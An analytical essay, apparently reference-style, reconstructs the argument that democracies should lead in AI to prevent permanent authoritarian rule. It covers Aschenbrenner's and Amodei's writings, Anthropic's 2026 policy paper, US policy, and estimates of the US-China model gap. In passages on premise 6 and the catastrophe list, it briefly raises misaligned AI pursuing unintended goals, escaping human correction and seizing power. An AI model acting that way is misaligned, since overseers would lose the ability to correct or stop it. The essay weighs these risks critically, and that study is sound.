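# The case for a democratic lead in AI to prevent permanent authoritarian rule, premise by premise

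## What the argument says and who makes it

Since about 2024, some AI company leaders, strategists and officials, most of them American, have argued that democracies should lead in AI to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They say that within a few years AI may do most of the work that the best human scientists, engineers and military planners do now, with millions of copies running at once. A government that had such AI while its rivals did not could overpower them. A dictatorship that had it could also replace the soldiers and police officers on whom every dictatorship has so far depended, and who have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. Because the machines would obey any order, nobody could then remove the dictator. China is a one-party state with the second-strongest AI industry in the world, so proponents conclude that the United States and its democratic allies should build very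 powerful AI first and stay ahead, partly by working faster and partly by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

The argument comes in two versions. In the domestic version, the danger is permanent repression inside the autocracy, and in the global version, it is one autocracy ruling the world or dictating terms to it. The same writers often hold both, but a policy that addresses one danger may do nothing about the other.

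### The terms

The argument concerns what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls powerful AI. He defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer and the internet as a remote employee would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei therefore calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), overlaps closely in meaning, but Amodei finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction associations. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level.

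Building such systems takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. American and allied firms design and make the best of these chips, which is why much of the argument is about export controls. The frontier is the capability of the best models at a given time. If one country leads another by nine months, the follower's best model today is about as capable as the leader's best model was nine months ago.

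A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI takes over the research that produces its successors, because each generation might then build a better one faster than people could. A rapid rise in AI ability with this cause is called an intelligence explosion. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. The country ahead when an intelligence explosion begins could extend its lead with each generation and might reach a decisive strategic advantage. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. The definition leaves open whether the holder would do so.

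Authoritarian lock-in is authoritarian rule that AI has made so secure that revolt, coup, succession or outside pressure can no longer end it. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop it. The most prominent advocates of a democratic lead accept that misalignment is a real danger. This complicates their case, because if people lost control of an AI, it would matter little which country had developed it.

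### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its starkest form in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He treated superintelligence as a weapon. He thought a lead of one to three years could be militarily decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was fast. He warned that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and use robotic police and AI informants to stay in power at home. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years, mainly to allow time to slow down for safety. He also wanted far tighter security at American labs, because he expected China to steal what it needed from them. He favored democracy because he had faith in societies that can correct their errors, and he wrote that he does not know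 what the right values are.

Aschenbrenner also proposed ending the contest with a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs, in exchange for safety norms and rules against the spread of superintelligence. Read strictly, the deal addresses only the global version of the argument. It would leave the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in charge at home, with whatever AI the deal allowed it, and Aschenbrenner offered Chinese citizens no way out of the lock-in he had described.

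*Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared four months later, is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poverty. In a few paragraphs on geopolitics, Amodei proposed, as his current guess, what he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would first seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the chip supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use that lead for military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for their support, a bit as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The remaining adversaries would grow more isolated until they were better off giving up the competition than continuing it. Amodei called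 the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

Amodei took the name "entente" from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei, unlike Aschenbrenner, wanted the coalition to change autocracies from within. He saw no strong reason to believe that AI inherently favours democracy, but he hoped that democracies with better AI could supply people everywhere with information and AI services that censors could not block, which would put repressive governments at a disadvantage. This addresses the domestic version, but it depends on people in an autocracy getting foreign AI that their government is determined to keep out.

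In January 2026, Amodei turned from the hopes for AI to its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power, with the CCP first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own. He conceded that a balance of power would not remove the danger. If several blocs had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could still hold down its own population, like the superstates of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He argued that democracies should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and should equip their own armed forces and intelligence services with AI. Because a lead would not be enough, he also wanted them to accept hard limits on how they use AI on their own citizens, and on that basis to build an international taboo against the worst uses.

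In another essay from 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turned the entente into something closer to an alliance with admission rules. He proposed that members share chips, defend each other, coordinate safety rules and renounce AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

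In *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic argued that quick action by the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with a current lead that it put at several months or more. It described two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its controls, and China has no equivalent of American labs' 2028 releases until 2029 or 2030. The bad one does not require China to take the lead. Washington has failed to act and Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China gains ground because it puts AI to work faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap, good-enough systems to poorer countries.

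Anthropic also rejected the picture Aschenbrenner had relied on, writing that calling the competition a race can give the false impression of a finish line beyond which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who adopts them fastest at home, whose systems the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. This view is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's, but if nobody wins conclusively, then neither would a China that led in 2028, and the fear of permanent rule needs some other support. Anthropic did not hold to this view throughout the paper, which also describes a chance to "lock in" the lead and calls 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

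### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells AI and has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. In its 2026 paper, the company makes three main requests. The first is to stop Chinese labs from getting American chips through smuggling or data centres in other countries. The second is to punish and deter distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. The third is to promote American AI exports. The first two would hamper competitors that offer similar products at lower prices, and the third would widen the market for Anthropic's products. The company also supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

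Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the host suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of a mission marketing. There is some evidence against this suspicion of self-interest. Amodei listed AI companies among the dangers, which he admitted was awkward for someone in his position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, rules that would apply to Anthropic too. Aschenbrenner also has a stake, since he founded an AI-focused investment fund after writing his essays.

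The company's interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check its factual claims against other sources, especially its claims about how far China is behind and how well chip controls work, though that interest does not make the conclusion false.

### How far the US government has adopted it

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, a version of their main demand reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China. The Commission put this first among 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted for the report. The programme would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear government contracts, and would give the AI industry's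 supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the American system for defence orders. The Commission can only advise, but early in 2025 Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate the AI industry.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan starts from the premise that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. One of its priorities is to export American AI as a complete package, from chips to applications.

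Officials expressed the same concern with advantage over the following year. The Commission's 2025 report, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), held that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy. In March 2026 a Commission working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), described a contest over AI that will shape the global balance of power for decades. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that members of both parties at a congressional hearing in June supported keeping the American lead. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from the chip to the finished model. Its 30 recommendations focus on AI, chips and data security,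 according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report on Chinese AI models that American businesses already use widely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best. The report compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which spread through American networks in the same way and then cost billions to remove.

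These documents mention authoritarian rule mostly to describe the adversary. The introduction to the Commission's 2024 report covers surveillance and the suppression of dissent in China, and ends by warning that China and its partners want to "reshape global norms" to suit their authoritarian regimes. That comes close to the global version of the argument. But the introduction does not claim that AI could make the Party's rule permanent, and the AGI recommendation names only "U.S. AGI leadership" as its goal. An official with that goal would want to beat China even if China were a democracy.

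The two motives lead to different policies on chips. Someone who fears AI-powered dictatorship would see any sale of advanced chips to China as a mistake, while someone who wants American dominance may find sales attractive because they spread American technology and make others depend on it. Amodei has compared that reasoning for sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

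The government had not settled the matter by the end of 2026. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American AI technology, which Anthropic had described in May as a gap in the law. In the same weeks President Trump backed Jensen Huang, whom the board of the chipmaker Nvidia had fired as chief executive and reinstated 11 days later. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the research firm Rhodium Group described American policy as lying between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and expected a middle course. It placed recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence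 explosion, at the center of the debate over trade controls, so at least that part of the argument has reached policy discussions.

The critics include the researchers Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want the United States to stay competitive in AI but oppose a Manhattan Project for it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave Amodei's January essay a mixed review in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

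## The argument written out as six premises

Proponents make their case in essays and policy papers, and none of them lists every claim it depends on. Written out in order, the claims are these:

1. An autocracy, most likely China, could be the first to build powerful AI.
2. Being first is decisive, because the country that gets there first can overpower every rival.
3. An autocracy with powerful AI would use it to make its rule at home permanent.
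4. An autocracy with a decisive advantage would impose its terms on other countries.
5. A democracy with the same advantage would act differently.
6. Pushing for a democratic lead lowers the total risk, including the risks that the push itself creates.

Conclusion: democracies should push for a lead in AI and hold on to it.

### Where proponents assert them

Premises 1 to 3 appear in the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that China has "a clear path to being competitive" because it could build more power plants and data centres than the United States and steal American algorithms. He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and Amodei compared the resulting contest to "a war between humans and mice". Aschenbrenner also warned that superintelligence could let dictators "lock in their power" at home, and in June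 2026 Amodei wrote of "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression".

Premise 4 has less support than it appears to. Aschenbrenner wrote that dictators with superintelligence would be able to "impose their will on other countries", and Amodei wrote that repression at home and power abroad could combine into a "global totalitarian dictatorship". Both statements are about what an autocracy could do, but don't establish that it would. Aschenbrenner admitted that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thought the stakes too high to rely on that.

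Proponents assert premise 5 with reservations. Anthropic holds that responsibility for shaping AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". But Aschenbrenner expected anyone who held superintelligence to feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition with it. Amodei called democracies an "immune system" against autocracy that could turn on the body it protects. In his view, laws and limits have to ensure that a democratic winner behaves well.

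### The premise that usually goes unstated

Advocates seldom state premise 6 explicitly. Amodei comes closest at the end of his January 2026 essay, where he argues that keeping chips from autocracies would give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner argued that with a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A two-month lead would be too short for either. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

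All of this is about the benefits of having a large lead, whereas premise 6 is about the effects of trying to get one. A country that tries may not succeed, and if its rival speeds up in response, the attempt may produce the close race that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear.

Without premise 6, the conclusion does not follow. Premises 1 to 5 imply that a democratic victory would be better than an autocratic one, but a person can accept that and still oppose racing. Someone who would much rather win a lawsuit than lose it may still have good reason to settle. A race could also end with neither side winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing: the rival may overtake you, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. A push for a lead could make an autocratic victory less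 likely and still be a mistake, if it raised the risk of war or loss of control by more than it lowered the risk of an autocratic victory.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on the belief that the operators of superintelligence will be able to control it, since a dictator cannot entrench himself with machines that don't obey him. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) found that the same belief underlies the whole "dominance doctrine", their name for the view that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive advantage. Premise 6 cannot simply rest on this belief, because it is partly about whether a developer in a hurry can keep control. If AI is harder to control, there is less reason to fear a dictator who commands it, but more reason to fear the race.

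*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a different objection to premise 6. It describes the proponents' view as a "Race-to-Safe-First Thesis", on which democracies must reach AGI first to keep authoritarian values from becoming entrenched worldwide. It argues that a country that reaches AGI without strong safeguards will lose control of the technology as it spreads, and the least scrupulous actors will end up with it. Aschenbrenner, who put great weight on security at the labs, would agree that leaks are dangerous, but he thinks democracies should secure the labs and keep racing.

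The best defence of premise 6 is that the alternatives are worse. Amodei argues that if democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement to stop. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because when a lead of months could be decisive, a signatory would gain too much by secretly restarting its programme. He argued that Cold War arms control was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive edge by building more. If they are right, holding back is dangerous too, and premise 6 needs only to show that pushing ahead is less dangerous. That depends heavily on what the rival would do if democracies held back. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

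### National self-interest and the good of the world

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to.

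This list only partly overlaps with the six premises. The assumption that it matters who holds the advantage covers premises 3 and 4 and part of premise 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also state explicitly that AGI is feasible soon, which premise 1 takes for granted. They require a rival that is racing or likely to race, whereas premise 1 requires only one that could come first. An autocracy might do that without much of a race. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought China could steal a finished model and use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

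Nothing on their list corresponds to premise 6, because their paper is an argument against it. They grant all four assumptions but argue that racing would still be a mistake because it raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, including for the likely winner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also separate the question of whether racing serves a nation's own interests from whether it is morally right, if people count equally wherever they live. On the self-interest version, an American victory only has to be better for Americans than a Chinese one. A United States that dictated terms to everyone else would meet that condition, so long as it did not oppress its own citizens. The moral version requires an American victory to be much better for the world as a whole, including people in India, Brazil and China. Only this version needs premise 5 in full, because the winner would have to leave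 other countries largely alone or use its power to spread liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct their objections at the self-interest version because it assumes less, and hold that the same objections defeat the moral one.

The self-interest version is easier to defend, but an official in Beijing could swap the names of the countries and conclude by the same reasoning that China must win. The moral version distinguishes the two sides, but only to the extent that premise 5 is true.

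Most proponents shift between appealing to national interests and appealing to a universal value. When Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of the free world is at stake, he appeals both to the interests of Americans and their allies and to a value he thinks everyone should share. The domestic version of the argument is almost entirely moral. The main victims of permanent repression in China would be Chinese people, as Amodei himself says, and an American who cared only about American interests would have little reason to risk nuclear war on their behalf.

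### What the global and domestic versions need

| Premise | Global version | Domestic version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An autocracy could be first | Yes | No, if AI somewhat behind the frontier is enough for repression |
| 2. Being first is decisive | Yes | No |
| 3. It would entrench its rule at home | No, though entrenchment would make foreign domination last longer | Yes |
| 4. It would impose terms abroad | Yes | No |
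| 5. A democratic winner would act differently | Yes, and in full for the moral case | Yes, in a special form: the winner must use its lead against repression in other countries |
| 6. Pushing for a lead lowers total risk | Yes | Yes |

The global version fails if any one of its premises fails. If no autocracy can get there first, there is no autocratic victory to prevent. If being first is not decisive, an autocracy that gets there first cannot dictate to everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing would then be much less frightening, because the other nations could at least resist together and might catch up in time. They do not count a contest without a decisive advantage as a race to AGI, so their reconstruction covers the global version but not the domestic one.

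The domestic version still holds if no bloc has a decisive advantage. Amodei, a proponent of the argument, gives the clearest explanation. He described a world of autocratic spheres in which no bloc can defeat the others, yet each government is safe from its own people because they have no powerful AI. A government whose AI is a year behind the best model in another sphere would still be safe from dissidents, because it only needs an advantage over its own citizens.

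Amodei goes further than the scenario requires. He thinks AI-powered totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in other autocracies that buy surveillance technology from it. He ranked undemocratic countries with large data centres as a lesser danger, but they could seize those centres and run someone else's models on them. Neither these countries nor the autocracies buying from China would be the first to develop the technology.

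### If second place is enough

This creates a problem for the domestic version. Suppose that a government needs only AI of a certain ability, and enough chips to run it, to make itself impossible to remove. If the leading democracy reaches that ability first and the autocracy reaches it later, the autocracy's government can still make itself impossible to remove. The democracy's lead prevents this only if the democracy uses it to keep the autocracy from getting the AI, or to force or induce the autocracy to behave differently.

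One reply is that a lag at least delays entrenchment. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China matches that year's American models in 2029 or 2030. Delaying the permanent subjection of more than a billion people by a year or two would be a real gain, and it might prove decisive if a leader died or a protest movement succeeded in that time. But a year or two is short compared with permanent rule, and there may be no delay at all. The lead is in the most advanced models, and if repression needs only models a year or two behind those, China could have what it needs before 2028 in either of Anthropic's scenarios.

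A better reply is that export controls limit the scale of repression. Compute determines how many copies of a model a government can run, and so how many conversations it can read or people it can follow. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. These gaps are large, but they are relative to the United States, and China's capacity for repression depends on whether it has enough compute to watch its own population. The government can allocate compute to its police before commercial customers, and better algorithms get more work out of each chip.

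Still, export controls are relevant to the domestic version because they deny AI to the autocracy. They would limit repression in China whether or not the United States was ahead. Speeding up AI development at home, the other half of the strategy, would not do the same. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs keep close to the frontier partly by distilling American models and using them in their own research. If so, each American advance also helps China, and racing could bring entrenchment there sooner. The domestic version is therefore a good argument for chip controls and lab security, but a much weaker one for faster development.

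To justify a lead in itself, the domestic version needs an account of how democracies would use it. Corr (2025), a supporter, gives a more explicit account than most in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, which reads the entente strategy as a plan with two stages. On this reading, democracies would first offer China benefits on condition that it ends its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. They would then defeat Chinese censorship, which would let citizens build a movement for democracy. Corr thinks this could work if democracies hold a monopoly on the most powerful AI, which is much more than a lead of 12 to 24 months. A Party leadership that had read the plan would also have an obvious reason to refuse the first offer.

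Amodei later made a weaker claim. He wrote in June 2026 that even if some countries never join the democratic coalition, it would still be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". Containment protects the neighbours of such a regime, but the lock-in would continue for the people living under it.

### Long chains and separate routes

An argument that needs several premises to all be true is at most as likely to succeed as its least likely premise, and usually less likely. If four premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, all four would be true only about 41 percent of the time. Each premise of the global version can therefore look plausible while the conclusion remains doubtful.

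The premises are not independent, however, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the probability of the whole argument. A fast intelligence explosion would make it more likely that being first is decisive, and a government with an overwhelming advantage might be more tempted to use it abroad than one with a slight edge. The probability to use for premise 4 is therefore its probability given that premises 1 and 2 are true. Links of this kind can make the whole argument much more probable, though never more probable than its least likely premise.

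Proponents also have more than one chain of premises. Permanent authoritarian rule could come from conquest by a foreign autocracy or from entrenchment at home, so the chance that at least one happens is higher than the chance of conquest alone. Showing that a decisive advantage is impossible would answer the argument about conquest but not the one about entrenchment. There may also be several routes to conquest. Amodei suggests that an autocracy might take over other countries with surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate.

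This only partly offsets the weakness. The routes share some assumptions, above all that powerful AI will arrive soon and will obey its owners, and if one of these is false, several routes are ruled out at once. Additional routes to the harm also do not automatically support the proposed remedy. A democratic lead might block conquest but do nothing about entrenchment, in which case the domestic danger would not strengthen the case for racing.

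Critics can use the same reasoning against premise 6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- misaligned AI seizes power
- someone uses obedient AI to dominate the world
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions ends in the collapse of society
- people gradually hand over control to AI

The premises rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Some may even be more likely if others are false, since misuse becomes more likely if AI turns out to be easy to control.

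Corr argues that even a small chance that AI will be as powerful as some expect is enough to require democracies to get ahead. A small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a burdensome precaution, and to that extent an argument with many uncertain premises may be good enough. But war and loss of control would also be terrible, so a small chance that racing leads to either is an equally good reason not to race.

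## Could an autocracy reach powerful AI first?

For premise 1 to hold, an autocracy must be able to build powerful AI, make a serious effort to do so, and finish before any democracy does. China's AI companies are among the best in the world, but that is weak evidence about whether its government wants superintelligence. Even a government that did want it could still come second.

China is the only serious candidate. Anthropic calls it the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier. The other undemocratic countries on Amodei's list could seize the data centres they host, but that would not make them first, because they would still need a steady supply of chips and researchers who could train the next model. The foreign companies that had provided both would presumably stop.

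### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap in months, counted between the release of a Chinese model and that of the older American model it matches.

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). The method comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Easy tasks that nearly every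 model solves barely affect the comparison, whereas in a simple average of scores they make the models look more alike.

CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had picked, made V4 look only two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and included two with non-public questions, which developers are unlikely to have trained on.

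In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and it performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it matched an American model from February, a lag of four. A few of the scores, in percent, show where the gap is:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
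|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese model is almost level on the mathematics and science tests but far behind on long programming and hacking tasks, so percentage comparisons can make the two countries look nearly equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October,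 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although the AI Index had already given a lower figure. These figures evidently use different measures, and none can be converted into a lead in months.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was the biggest challenge to the idea of a comfortable American lead. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" that lead after it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. Moonshot's own results were more modest. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*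 (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Since the best open-weight models are now Chinese, the Chinese lag at that time was probably about four months on this index, half of what CAISI found that spring. The choice of benchmarks evidently changes the estimate by several months.

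In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. The estimates for 2026 therefore run from about four months to nine. Anthropic's description in May, "at least several months", was fair and remained so at the end of the year.

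All these comparisons use released models. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, pointed out that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Chinese labs may be holding models back too, but American companies have more compute to use on models they don't sell, so the real gap is probably larger than the gap between released models.

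### Chips, energy, talent and capital

China's chances of closing the gap depend first on chips. According to the Huawei projections that Anthropic cites, Nvidia will produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips. The estimate of an 11-fold American advantage compares the compute each country would have if Washington tightened its controls. Manufacturing is China's bottleneck because its factories lack extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

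Aschenbrenner expected chips to be less of a problem for China. In 2024, *Situational Awareness* noted that China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and that the performance per dollar of Huawei's version was only two or three times worse. He left open how many China could produce, which has turned out to be the difficulty. He thought the largest training clusters would run short of electricity before they ran short of chips. China is well placed to supply that electricity, since it had added about as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total.

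China isn't short of talent either. Anthropic calls Chinese researchers world-class, and the AI Index credited China with 41 percent of the top papers. The United States is far ahead in capital, with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the same index. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. But after Z.ai went public in January 2026, investors drove its market value from $7 billion to $65 billion by July, so a Chinese lab with good models can raise money, though it can't easily spend that money on enough advanced chips.

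### Whether compute settles the contest

In its May paper, Anthropic treated compute as the decisive input. It argued that most past gains in AI came from using more compute, and that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's own chief science officer, then provided some contrary evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. At about the same time, 机器之心 reported, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

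That is within reach of a country with far fewer chips than the United States. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 30,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would complete 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese models from 2025 are mostly around 4 × 10^24 operations, with 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A run of 10^26 would be much larger, but not impossible. The largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish's statement covers only most of them. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that international agreements based on monitoring large data centres may no longer work, because dangerous models might soon need only small ones.

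Better algorithms also help followers catch up. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about six-fold each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked only at the models that reached each level most cheaply, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrived at a fall of 16- to 60-fold. Suppose a follower has one eleventh of the leader's compute and can use all the same algorithms. It reaches the leader's present level once the compute required has fallen eleven-fold, which takes ln 11 / ln g years if requirements fall g-fold each year:

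- 16 months if g is 6
- 10 months if g is 16
- 7 months if g is 60

The measured lag of four to nine months is near or below the low end of this range. One reason may be that the actual difference in compute is smaller than eleven-fold, and another is that Chinese labs distil American models.

This arithmetic explains how a country with a fraction of the compute can stay within a year of the leader, but not how it could get ahead, because the leader has the same algorithms and more chips to run them on. China would have to find better algorithms and keep them secret to overtake the leader. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because labs discover them by running large numbers of experiments. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The final training run may use only a small part of a lab's compute. *Pacing AI via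 Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which 64 percent of a company's compute goes to research on making models more capable.

So Kaplan's statement counts against the hope that chip controls can keep China years behind, but much less against the claim that they can keep China from reaching powerful AI first.

### Ways around the compute gap

American export rules restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In May, Anthropic pointed to gaps in the rules on deep ultraviolet machines, an older generation of chipmaking equipment, and on servicing them. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access deals with a different gap, which had let a Chinese company rent a data centre in another country and train its models on chips that never entered China. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well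 it works.

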